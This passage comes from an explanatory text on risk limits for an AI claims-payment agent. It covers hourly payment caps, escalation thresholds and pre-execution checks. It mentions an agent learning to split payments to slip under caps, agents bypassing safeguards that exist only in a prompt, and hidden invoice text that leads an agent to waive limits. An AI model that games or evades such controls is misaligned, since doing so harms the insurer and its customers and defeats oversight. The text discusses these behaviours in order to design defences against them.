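With the cap, failures add $50,000 or $200,000 to the ordinary loss of $300,000. The expected loss falls from $411,000 to about $303,000, while the 97 per cent expected shortfall falls from $4 million to $0.4 million. A manager who looked only at expected loss would value the cap at about $108,000 a year and might remove it after a few complaints about slow payment.

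Whether the cap works depends on how the hours are counted and how soon someone notices a fault. If the count restarts on the hour, a fault that runs from 9.30 to 13.30 touches five hours and can cost $250,000, so the insurer should count over any 60 minutes. A fault that starts at six on a Friday evening and goes unnoticed until eight on Monday morning lasts 62 hours and can cost $3.1 million. A daily cap would help little, because the agent's legitimate payments come to about $240,000 a day, nearly the whole tolerance. It is simpler to let the agent pay only while someone who can stop it is on duty.

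If a hailstorm triples the number of claims, honest payments reach $90,000 an hour, and the cap delays $40,000 of them just when customers most need the money. The insurer needs a way to raise the cap for a day and a named person authorized to do it. Otherwise, staff will probably raise it after the first storm and leave it there.

Finally, the tolerance applies to the total loss from an event, across all the agents involved. If a second agent runs on the same vendor's model and also has a cap of $50,000 an hour, one bad update could cost $400,000 in four hours, so the two agents have to share the $62,500 hourly limit.

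### Zillow's houses

A shared error proved expensive for the property website Zillow in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, bought houses, renovated them and resold them some months later. The company wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. It meant to earn a small, steady return on many sales without betting on house prices, which required forecasting those prices three to six months ahead. On its November 2021 call with investors, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 200 basis points, or 2 percentage points, of breaking even.

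That was a risk tolerance, and for a time the business kept to it. In the third quarter of 2020, Zillow lost an average of $2,868, or 90 basis points, on each home it sold, and ended the quarter with 665 homes in stock. Returns then swung from a gain of 576 basis points in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 500 to 700 basis points in the fourth. When it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter of 2021 alone, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought.

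Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, reports full-year write-downs of $407.9 million and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million for the division. It also reports a median error of 7.26 per cent for the Zestimate, the website's automatic valuation, on homes that were not on the market. Zillow did not necessarily use the Zestimate to set its offers, but the figure gives an idea of how accurately software could value a single house. If errors of that size were independent, they would nearly cancel out over 9,680 purchases, leaving an average error of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. The third-quarter write-down was about 8 per cent of Zillow's average selling price for homes that year.

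There were many reasons for the errors to run in the same direction. If house prices rise more slowly than a model predicts, all its recent offers are too high. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too generous, and only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to the company. Bank of America's analysts looked at more than 300 of the homes and concluded that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, 2021, *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*).

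The target of 200 basis points could not have stopped any of this, because the company learns its return on a house only when it resells it. By then it may have bought thousands more. Its borrowings under credit facilities, mostly for buying homes, rose from $987 million to $2.67 billion in a single quarter, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have taken effect sooner. With a limit of 3,000, an error of $31,000 a home would have cost at most about $93 million.

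But such a limit would have clashed with the business plan, since the company believed that Zillow Offers would become consistently profitable only at a large scale. It eventually decided that the volatility was more than it could tolerate. Deriving a limit from a risk appetite can show that an activity doesn't fit within that appetite at all, and this costs much less to discover during planning than after launch.

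The Zillow case is limited evidence. The board also blamed a shortage of renovation capacity, the pandemic and the labour market, and Zillow later reported smaller fourth-quarter inventory losses than it had expected. The company did not attribute its losses to software that acted without approval. The case is still a good example of correlated error in price forecasts, and people who approve each purchase using the same forecast will make the same mistake.

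### Tools and irreversible acts

Financial limits are easier to set because money is already measured in numbers. The insurer also has to decide what kinds of action the agent may take. For this it can draw on the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for any organisation that uses agents. It comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a separate body from the financial supervisor, MAS. The framework recommends limits on an agent's access to tools and systems, its freedom to decide how to carry out a task, and the area it can affect if it malfunctions.

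Under the rule of least privilege, an agent gets only the tool access its task requires. Permissions should normally expire with the task or session, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA suggests limiting an agent's freedom of decision in routine work by requiring it to follow a fixed procedure. To limit the area of impact, an organisation can run the agent in a closed environment and prepare a way to take it offline.

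IMDA also advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits, which give the same answer every time, and to build them into the system. If an agent should never search the web, engineers should remove its access to the search tool instead of instructing it not to search. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards that exist only in its prompt. But the framework accepts that a second model may be the better safeguard against harmful content, which takes too many forms for a fixed rule to describe.

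IMDA lists irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments, as points at which an organisation should consider requiring a person's approval. Requiring approval for every payment would defeat the purpose of the claims agent, whose job is to make payments. The framework also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. This is more practical because the insurer can absorb the loss of $300 paid to the wrong customer more easily than $2 million, although both payments are irreversible.

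Applied to the claims agent, these ideas might produce the following limits.

| Act | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pay a claim | Up to $2,000 each and $50,000 in any 60 minutes, while staff are on duty |
| Read files | Only the claim in hand and its policy |
| Change a claim's status | Allowed, and the system keeps the earlier status |
| Write to a customer | Approved templates only |
| Change bank details | No access |
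| Refuse a claim or cancel a policy | No access, so the agent passes the case to a handler |
| Delete a record | No access |

Companies have contributed their own examples to the framework. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of request to its IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets. It diagnoses another 30 per cent but waits for an engineer's approval before acting. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

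Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. The limit is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. This method suits payroll particularly well because the company knows almost exactly what it should pay. An insurer has to set its limit much further above its average, and the gang with the script can exploit the difference.

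Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither reports how many errors the limits have stopped. IMDA's advice on limits also leaves each organisation to set its own numbers.

### Limits inside the optimisation

So far the limits have stood outside the agent. Designers can also build a limit into what the agent learns to do. The standard mathematics is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in a state s chooses an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. The constrained version adds a cost c and a bound d on the expected total cost:

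maximise over π: E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here t counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. For the claims agent, the state is the claim and what the agent knows about it, and the actions are to pay, ask for another document or pass the case to a handler. The reward might be the number of claims the agent settles correctly and quickly, and the cost is the money it pays wrongly.

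A common training method enforces the bound d through a penalty weight, λ. The agent learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost. If the average cost is above d, the training program raises λ, which makes the agent more cautious. If it is below d, the program lowers λ. Ideally, λ settles at the lowest value that keeps the average cost within the bound.

The weakness lies in the word "expected". The bound applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it with many small losses or with one rare disaster. A chance constraint addresses this by limiting how often the loss L may exceed some amount b:

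P(L > b) ≤ δ

A chance constraint has the same blind spot as value at risk, because it ignores how far above b the loss goes. An expected-shortfall constraint, ES_α(L) ≤ b, takes the size of the worst losses into account. It looks awkward to optimise, since the worst cases change whenever the policy does. But Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that expected shortfall is also the solution to a simple minimisation:

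ES_α(L) = min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / (1 − α) }

A training program can adjust v along with the policy. With the insurer's figures and v = $0.3 million, the average excess is 0.02 × $1.7m + 0.01 × $7.7m = $0.111m. Dividing by 0.03 gives $3.7 million, and adding v gives $4 million, as before.

The choice of constraint decides whether the claims agent passes. The bounds in this table are only examples.

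| Constraint on the yearly loss | Without the hourly cap | With the hourly cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most $450,000 | $411,000, met | $303,000, met |
| At most a 3% chance of losing over $1m | 3%, met | 0%, met |
| 97% expected shortfall of at most $1m | $4m, broken | $0.4m, met |

An agent that could lose $8 million in a morning satisfies the first two.

Even a well-chosen constraint depends on the experience used to train the agent. Suppose the insurer trains the agent on 100 simulated years, with a 1 per cent chance of the four-hour failure in each year. The probability that the failure never occurs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, in which case the constraint will appear to be comfortably met during training. Simulating more years would solve this problem, but it wouldn't add faults that nobody thought to simulate. The constraint also doesn't cover faults outside the policy.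 For example, a broken payment program could send every instruction twice even if the agent's decisions were sound.

Because the $50,000 cap is enforced from outside the agent, it applies in every hour, including hours unlike anything in training, and it holds whether a failure comes from a bad model, a thief or a programming error. It requires no estimate of probability. This assumes that the check works and that the agent cannot get around it. But the cap does not distinguish honest claims from false ones, so during a failure it still lets through the first $50,000 of claims, valid or not.

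The insurer would like both an agent trained to make few mistakes and a cap on the damage when it makes many. It may not be able to have both, because a company that rents a vendor's language model usually can't retrain it under its own constraint. The company can write the limit into the prompt, which IMDA considers the weaker kind of safeguard, or enforce the limit outside the model.

Combining the two may also lead the agent to learn ways around the cap. If it earns its reward for each claim it settles, it may pay the small claims first and leave the large ones waiting when the hour's money runs short. If it cannot pay $3,000 at once, it may learn to make two payments of $1,500. Both habits follow from the reward and require no bad intent. The insurer can prevent the second by applying the $2,000 limit to the whole claim instead of to each payment.

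### Harms without a price

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that it treats harm to people like a financial loss. A company can reasonably have an appetite for losing money, because the money is its own, but the harm falls on other people. Suppose the agent could refuse claims, and wrongly refused to pay for a family's emergency housing after a fire. An insurer that enters this in its model as a cost of $500 has decided that saving $501 elsewhere would make up for it. The λ in the training method is this sort of exchange rate. The family never agreed to it, and the insurer is likely to set it too low because it doesn't bear the harm.

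One reply is that companies already accept some risk to people, whether or not they write it down. An insurer knows that its human claims handlers will wrongly refuse some claims, and it could reduce the number by hiring more handlers. Governments weigh small risks of death against money when they choose which road junctions to rebuild. On this view, a company that refuses to put a price on risk still makes the trade-off, but prevents anyone from examining it.

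That seems right for risks that nobody can remove entirely, but some harms should be prohibited rather than weighed against benefits. The claims agent has no power to refuse a claim, so the insurer doesn't need to decide how many wrongful refusals by software it would tolerate. Mathematically, the designers remove the action from the set the agent can choose from, so the agent can't take it however large the reward. Dayos similarly kept its agent away from security changes, although it did so to protect its systems.

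Prohibitions have drawbacks too. Every claim that the agent may not refuse goes to a handler, who may take a week and may also get it wrong. If the insurer prohibited every act that could hurt someone, it would have to prohibit paying claims, since a mistaken payment can leave a customer with a debt to repay. A prohibition also works well only when a computer can recognise the act. Engineers can remove the agent's access to bank details, but they have no similar way to prevent unfairness, which could occur in a decision as ordinary as which customers to ask for more documents.

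A reasonable policy prohibits specific acts that would do grave harm and that the agent doesn't need to perform, such as refusing a claim or disclosing a medical report. For the harms that remain possible, the board can set tolerances in people instead of dollars, such as how many customers may wait more than ten days for money they are owed. The figure still expresses a trade-off, but managers can't offset it against savings on wages, and a director who thinks it is too high can object without first agreeing on what a customer's distress is worth.

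## Deciding when a case goes to a person

The claims agent could pay every claim within its limits alone, but some will be doubtful enough that a handler should look at them first. The insurer needs a rule for picking these out. An escalation threshold is the value of a risk measure at which a case must pass to a person. If the insurer sets it too low, handlers spend time approving sound payments, and if it sets it too high, the agent pays claims that a handler would have stopped.

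### The rule for a single claim

Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. If the agent pays alone, the expected loss is pL. If a handler reviews the claim first, the insurer spends c and still loses L whenever the decision is wrong and the handler misses it. Review is therefore cheaper when

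c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a review can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a handler costs the insurer $60 an hour and spends 12 minutes on a claim, so c is $12, and that handlers catch 80 per cent of errors. The threshold for p is then $12 divided by 0.8 × L. A $2,000 claim should go to a handler if its chance of being wrong is above 0.75 per cent, and a $300 claim if the chance is above 5 per cent. A claim for less than $15 should never go to a handler on these grounds, because even a certain error would cost less than finding it.

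If handlers catch only 40 per cent of errors, which is quite possible when they approve payments all day, each review is worth half as much and both thresholds double, to 1.5 and 10 per cent. The rule then sends fewer claims to review, although managers who discover that their reviewers are missing errors may want to send them more.

The insurer shouldn't review every claim. An average claim of $300 has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so a $12 review prevents an expected loss of $1.20. Reviewing all 200,000 claims would cost $2.4 million a year and prevent about $240,000 of ordinary errors.

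C. K. Chow published the best-known version of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition programs that may decline to classify difficult cases. Chow's rule is the case d = 1, in which the person who takes over is always right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. If rejecting a case costs 0.2 times as much as an error, the program answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80 per cent, answers "no" when it is below 20 per cent, and rejects anything in between. If the insurer's reviewers were always right, the thresholds would fall to 0.6 per cent for a $2,000 claim and 4 per cent for a $300 one.

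Reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a condition that allows for both. Review is worthwhile when p − r > c/L, where p is the chance that the decision is wrong before review, r is the chance that it is wrong afterwards, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from a wrong decision. If handlers catch 80 per cent of errors but spoil one sound decision in 200, the error probability above which a $2,000 claim is worth reviewing rises from 0.75 per cent, the figure for perfect review, to about 1.4 per cent.

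### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 15 per cent of the day's 800 claims, or 120, qualify for review. At 12 minutes each, a handler can review 40 in an eight-hour day, so the work takes three handlers and leaves them no slack. The daily number of reviews varies by about 10 either way, and handlers can't use a quiet day's idle time on a busy day, so a queue will slowly build up.

With only two people, the queue grows by 40 claims every day. After ten working days, 400 claims are waiting and a new one takes five days to reach a handler. The insurer then has to slow the agent down or raise the threshold. Slowing the agent enough to keep reviews at 80 a day would limit it to settling about 530 claims a day, which would delay many customers whose claims are sound.

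Raising the threshold is usually better, and the insurer can calculate how far to raise it. It ranks the claims by p × d × L and sends the top 80 to handlers. If the eightieth review would prevent an expected loss of $20, the insurer should act as though every review cost $20, because using a handler's time on another claim means giving up that saving. The threshold becomes 1.25 per cent for a $2,000 claim and 8.3 per cent for a $300 one. Economists call the extra $8 above the actual cost of a review a shadow price, meaning the value of a little more of something scarce, in this case handlers' time.

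Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how the risk threshold for escalating a case should change from hour to hour. In their model, cases arrive at random, a fixed team reviews the ones that the software escalates, and the software sometimes drifts into a state where it makes more errors at the same stated risk. The best threshold rises as the queue grows and falls when the software drifts. Beyond a certain combination of workload and drift, no threshold can keep the error rate acceptable without the queue growing endlessly, so an insurer would need more reviewers or fewer claims.

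An organization may also be able to give the agent more computing resources for its first attempt. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a chatbot that resolves more requests when it gets more computing resources and passes the rest to a person. The method chooses how much computing to give each request and which queue the person should serve next, while learning how good the chatbot and the person are at each type of task. It did better than simpler policies in simulations. The model assumes that the chatbot's chance of success rises in proportion to the computing it gets. This assumption makes the proofs easier but is unlikely to hold for a claim with a missing document.

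### Estimating the chance of an error

The insurer can look up L and measure c, but it has to estimate p for every claim. The simplest estimate is based on the agent's own confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the agent's stated chance of error matches how often it is wrong. For example, a calibrated agent is wrong on about 2 per cent of the claims to which it gives a 2 per cent chance of error.

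The insurer can make a first check with figures it already has. Without review, the agent's ordinary errors cost about $1,200 a day, and handlers could prevent $960 of that. A claim meets the rule only if review is expected to save more than $12, so fewer than 80 claims a day can meet it. If the agent flags 120, some of its estimates of p are too high. Two reviewers can handle 80 claims a day, so the insurer should correct the estimates before hiring a third.

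A closer check requires claims with known right answers, including claims that the agent was sure about. If handlers see only escalated claims, the insurer never learns how many errors are among the others. Sending eight randomly chosen claims a day to a handler would cost $24,000 a year and produce 2,000 checked claims. By Lonkar's formula for samples with no errors, the insurer needs 398 independent claims to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.75 per cent. It would want to show this for each kind of claim, and 2,000 claims are enough for at most five kinds.

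Lonkar also warns that an agent can be highly confident in each part of a decision without the whole decision being reliable enough. Suppose a payment depends on ten facts from the documents, and the agent is 99.5 per cent likely to read each one correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it misreads at least one is 4.9 per cent, more than six times the threshold for a $2,000 claim.

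Chow's rule is also no longer optimal when the probabilities are inexact, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The insurer might use one for car claims and another for travel claims if the agent is overconfident about only one of them. More thresholds require more data, though. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes recalibrating the scores instead, so that a single threshold works for every class.

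Their survey distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. The case may be ambiguous, such as a photograph that fits both hail damage and an old dent, or it may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A model can be confident and wrong about a novel case. A separate program can compare each new claim with past ones and send the least similar to a handler, however confident the agent is.

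#### Learning to defer

The rule so far uses one value of d for all claims, but handlers deal with some kinds of error better than others. Learning to defer trains a model to decide whether to answer or pass the case to an expert, taking into account how well each is likely to do. Wang and Rachev trace this method to papers from 2018 and 2019.

If handlers catch 90 per cent of inflated repair bills but only 30 per cent of doctored photographs, the threshold for sending them a $2,000 claim is about 0.7 per cent for a suspect bill and 2 per cent for a suspect photograph. A claim with a 1 per cent chance of an inflated bill should therefore go to a handler, while one with a 1.5 per cent chance of a doctored photograph should not, even though it is more likely to be fraudulent. An image specialist would be a better reviewer for the second claim.

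To learn this, the insurer needs many past claims with both the handler's decision and the right answer, and the results go out of date when experienced handlers leave. Wang and Rachev also object that learning to defer usually gives each review a fixed cost, as if people were always available. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops the related assumption that reviewers perform equally well all day. It gives the model the reviewer's workload so far, along with the details of the case, and sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that people handle. If a handler's catch rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent by the afternoon because of fatigue, the threshold for a $2,000 claim would rise from 0.75 to 1 per cent.

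#### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the error rate that the company will accept. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The insurer takes n past claims with known answers and a setting λ that controls caution, so that more claims go to a person as λ rises. Each past claim has a loss ℓᵢ(λ), which never exceeds some maximum B and never increases as λ rises. The insurer then chooses the lowest λ for which

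(ℓ₁(λ) + … + ℓₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next claim is at most α.

Suppose an unreviewed wrong payment counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, so B is 1. With 1,999 checked claims and a target of 0.2 per cent, the insurer needs the lowest λ that leaves at most three wrong payments unreviewed. The agent would make about ten errors in that many claims, so about seven of them must go to handlers. If the agent's confidence scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but handlers will also have to review many more sound claims.

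The guarantee covers only claims the agent pays without review, so errors that handlers miss add to the total. It is also an average over all claims, and the error rate could be well below 0.2 per cent for car claims and far above it for travel claims. The guarantee needs more data when individual losses can be large. If the insurer counts dollars instead of errors, B is $2,000, and with 1,999 claims the term containing B adds $1 to the average loss per claim, while errors would cost only $1.50 per claim without any review.

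Most importantly, the past claims and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning any order of them would have been equally likely. This assumption is reasonable for a steady stream of similar claims. It fails when the vendor updates the model, when a storm brings in a new kind of claim, or when a gang studies which claims the agent pays without review.

### How well language models know when to escalate

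A company can tell a language model to consult a person when it is unsure, instead of calculating a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight models behave when given this option. In four main tasks, the models predicted human decisions or preferences, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each model received a case and a note on how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case.

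The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the note to estimate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For two other models the estimate was above 100 per cent, so they would tend to escalate even when a prediction was certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

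The researchers then removed the note and calculated the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. The models were overconfident, with implied accuracy above true accuracy, in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy of 80 per cent was close to its true accuracy of 78 per cent only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of online comments.

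Some models did better when told the costs of errors and escalation. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate any case it is less than 75 per cent likely to get right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the right choice 62 per cent of the time without the costs in its prompt and 64 per cent with them. Letting it reason at length without the costs made no difference, but giving it both raised the figure to 79 per cent. GPT-5-mini went from 65 to 87 per cent with both.

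After further training on worked examples of the calculation, the Qwen model was right almost 100 per cent of the time when the note included the accuracy, even on a task it had not trained on. But it had not learned to estimate p, only to apply the rule. When the note left out the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

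The claims agent would face a harder test, because an error on a $2,000 claim costs 167 times as much as a review, while the highest ratio in the training experiment was 50. At that cost, even with perfect reviewers, the agent should pay a claim without review only when its confidence is at least 99.4 per cent. The study covers yes-or-no predictions by a few models, so its exact thresholds may not apply to newer models. Its results still give a company good reason to measure a model's threshold before relying on the model, and again after an update.

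It is safer to let the model supply evidence about p and have ordinary software apply the rule. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does something similar for content moderation. A second model uses signals such as the first model's stated confidence to estimate whether the first model's answer is right. The threshold comes from the costs of errors and reviewers' time, and the researchers tune it on examples held out of training.

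The timing of an escalation also affects how much a person can do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a request was beyond the agent's abilities, human workers could generally compensate, though this took longer. They were much less effective once the customer had become upset. Workers who stepped in before the software escalated a chat could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood, although they may have picked the chats that were easiest to save.

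### Confidence, money, reversibility and authority

Companies often prefer triggers simpler than p × d × L because staff can understand them and auditors can check them. Each of these triggers has a different weakness for the claims agent.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Escalate if the chance of error is above 2% | Treats a $20 claim like a $2,000 one |
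| Money | Escalate any claim above $1,000 | Sends plain large claims and misses doubtful smaller ones |
| Reversibility | Escalate any act that the insurer can't undo | Includes every payment |
| Authority | Escalate if the policy document is out of date or another document contradicts it | Needs reliable records of which document applies |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rule under which an agent escalates a case if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. Combining the three triggers catches more bad decisions than using any one alone, but it also sends more cases to people, and the rule doesn't account for how many people are available to review them.

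Two recent proposals for large organisations go further. In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, Sarker (2026) multiplies the chance of error by the severity of the impact, much like p × L, and caps the result. Sarker also sets a separate threshold for authority, meaning the standing of the evidence. An agent that relies on a superseded regulation should not proceed, however confident it is. This is a sensible addition, because a claims agent that reads last year's policy document perfectly will be confident in a wrong answer.

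Sarker compared this policy with one based on confidence alone in 200 simulations of 10,000 invented decisions. Both policies automated about 44 per cent of cases. The error rate among those was 12.3 per cent with confidence alone and 8.8 per cent with the fuller policy, and high-impact errors fell from 11.9 to 2.5 per 1,000. The simulation's design made such a result very likely, because Sarker generated the errors from a score that combined the model's confidence with authority and other factors. The fuller policy had access to that score, while the other had access only to the confidence. The simulation also leaves out what human reviewers do with the cases they receive. Sarker presents the simulation as a check of the framework's logic, not as evidence of how the framework would perform in a company.

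*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sorts actions by amount, reversibility and level of risk. An agent performs small, reversible actions alone, and people check intermediate ones afterwards. A person must approve actions above a threshold before the agent performs them, and agents may not perform some actions at all. Each organisation sets the amounts according to its risk appetite. Goujon reports no test of the design, and it has not been peer reviewed.

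Goujon also sends every irreversible action to a person. For the claims agent, that would mean 20 handlers doing 800 reviews a day, which would cost the $2.4 million a year calculated earlier. Reversibility works better as a factor in L. If the insurer usually recovers half of a mistaken payment to a regular repair shop, L is half the payment and the threshold for p doubles.

An insurer could reasonably combine these ideas by checking authority first and then applying p × d × L to the claims that pass. Authority comes first because a payment under the wrong policy document is unsound whatever the amount. No field trial has yet shown that either proposal, or this combination, reduces losses.

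### Where thresholds break

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the agent always understates its chance of error by 2.5 percentage points, a threshold of 0.75 per cent works like one of 3.25 per cent. A $2,000 claim with a true risk of 3 per cent would then be paid without review, although a $12 review would save $48 on average. Paying ten such claims a day without review would cost the insurer $90,000 a year more than reviewing them.

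Overconfidence is worse when it affects many claims at once. In the common-cause failure described earlier, the false claims look sound to the agent, which gives each a low p, so none reaches a handler. The escalation threshold does not protect against this, and the insurer has to rely on the hourly cap and on monitoring for trends across many decisions.

Changes in the data can also overwhelm the reviewers. After a hailstorm triples the number of claims to 2,400 a day, an escalation rate of 15 per cent produces 360 reviews a day, which takes nine people. If the agent is also less sure about hail damage and escalates 25 per cent, the 600 reviews take 15 people. Wang and Rachev point out that drift creates the most demand for reviewers when the software most depends on them, and that retraining a model can take weeks. The insurer could prepare by training staff from other departments to review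 claims, or by deciding which claims can wait.

Splitting a payment defeats the rule even when the probabilities are correct. Reviewing a $2,000 payment with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong saves an expected $32, so the payment goes to a handler. If it is split into four $500 payments with the same risk, reviewing each one saves an expected $8, and the agent pays all four without review. As with the $2,000 limit, the insurer should apply the rule to the whole claim, and L should also include other recent payments to the same bank account. Goujon's design includes a broader defence, which gives an agent advance permission for a class of actions, with a quota and a short expiry date. All parts of a split payment count towards the same quota. A thief could still spread the money over many names and accounts, and it is unclear how well a quota would work against that.

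Queues cause trouble even when every escalation is correct. Suppose a family needs $1,500 for emergency housing after a fire, and the agent sends the claim to a handler because a receipt is blurred. If handlers take claims in order of arrival and the wait is five days, the family waits behind hundreds of claims for cracked phone screens. The insurer can add the harm of waiting to c and escalate only if p × d × L exceeds the total. If each day of waiting does $10 of harm, the threshold for this claim would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the agent would probably pay it. But this again puts a price on a family's distress, and fraudsters would soon learn to make every claim sound urgent.

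It is simpler to give urgent claims their own queue and keep part of each handler's day free for them. The insurer also has to decide what happens to a claim that nobody reaches. If the agent pays automatically after two days without an answer and the queue is five days long, it will pay most escalated claims without review.

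## Checking each action before it is carried out

The insurer now has limits for its claims agent and a rule for sending doubtful claims to a handler, but neither has any effect until a program applies it to each payment. A pre-execution check automatically tests a proposed action against the limits before the action takes effect. When the agent proposes a payment, the check permits it, refuses it or refers it to a person.

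### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $1,400 for damage from a burst pipe and estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that this decision is wrong.

The check first verifies the agent's identity by comparing its digital credential with the insurer's inventory. It refuses the payment if the agent is unregistered or runs an untested version. It then verifies that the agent is authorized to take this particular action. The claims agent may pay only the claim it is handling, and only to the bank account on the policy.

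The check then applies the limits. The $1,400 payment is below the $2,000 maximum, provided that earlier payments on the same claim don't take the total above it. Other limits depend on the current state of risk, which changes from minute to minute. The agent has paid out $31,000 in the past 60 minutes, so this payment would bring the total to $32,400, within the $50,000 cap, and someone who can stop the agent is on duty. Finally, a review would cost $12 and prevent an expected loss of only 0.005 × 0.8 × $1,400 = $5.60, so the check permits the payment without one.

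A single change in the facts could alter the result.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The inventory doesn't list the agent | Refuse |
| The money would go to an account that isn't on the policy | Refuse |
| The chance of error is 2 per cent, so a review would save $22.40 | Refer to a handler |
| The agent has already paid $49,000 in the past 60 minutes | Hold until the total falls |
| Nobody who can stop the agent is on duty | Hold until someone is |

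Programmers can easily get two details wrong. Suppose the hourly total is $48,000 and two payments of $1,400 arrive at once. Each would pass on its own by bringing the total to $49,400, but together they bring it to $50,800, which is over the limit. The check must therefore reserve the money at the moment it approves a payment. Each approval must also cover one exact amount, payee and claim, or the agent could get approval for one payment and send another.

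A payment that a handler changes needs a fresh check too. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a research design for controlling agents, sends any action that a reviewer has modified back to the start of the checks. Otherwise, a handler who mistyped $1,400 as $14,000 would bypass every limit.

The check records every proposal, including those it refuses, along with the figures and rules it used, the outcome and the time. An agent that tries 50 forbidden payments before it finds a permitted one needs attention, and a list of completed payments would show only the permitted one.

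### Why the check belongs outside the agent

An agent cannot reliably enforce its own limits, because whatever corrupts its decision may also corrupt its judgement of those limits. If hidden text in an invoice causes the claims agent to accept a false claim as genuine, the same text might cause it to waive the $2,000 maximum.

Besanson ranks four places where a company can put a limit on an agent, from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the prompt, followed by the code that runs the agent's steps, which the agent may find a way around. A limit inside the payment tool is stronger because the tool can block a payment whatever the agent writes. The strongest limits sit outside the agent's software, for example in a network gateway or in an account's permissions.

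This idea is much older than language models. Computer security specialists call such a checkpoint a reference monitor. It must run on every access, be protected from tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse. The simplest way for the insurer to meet the first condition is to give the bank credentials to the check and not to the agent. If an engineer leaves an old password in the agent's settings, the agent can pay without going through the check.

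Training the agent with a large penalty for breaking a rule is no substitute, as Besanson shows with a small example. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε, but with probability ε it breaks the rule and costs a penalty M. On average the risky action pays better whenever

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0

which is the same as

ε < G / (G + M)

Some risks are small enough to be worth taking however large the penalty. If the agent earns 1 point for settling a claim and loses 10,000 for a breach, it gains by taking any risk of a breach below 1 in 10,001. Over 200,000 claims a year, that could allow about 20 breaches.

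Besanson's alternative is to forbid every action that might break the rule. Like any prohibition, this works only when a computer can recognise the act, such as a payment above $2,000. It would not work for a rule against paying false claims, because any claim might be false, so the agent could not pay any of them. An outside check can verify amounts, payees and permissions exactly, but it can only estimate whether a customer is honest.

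### The delay

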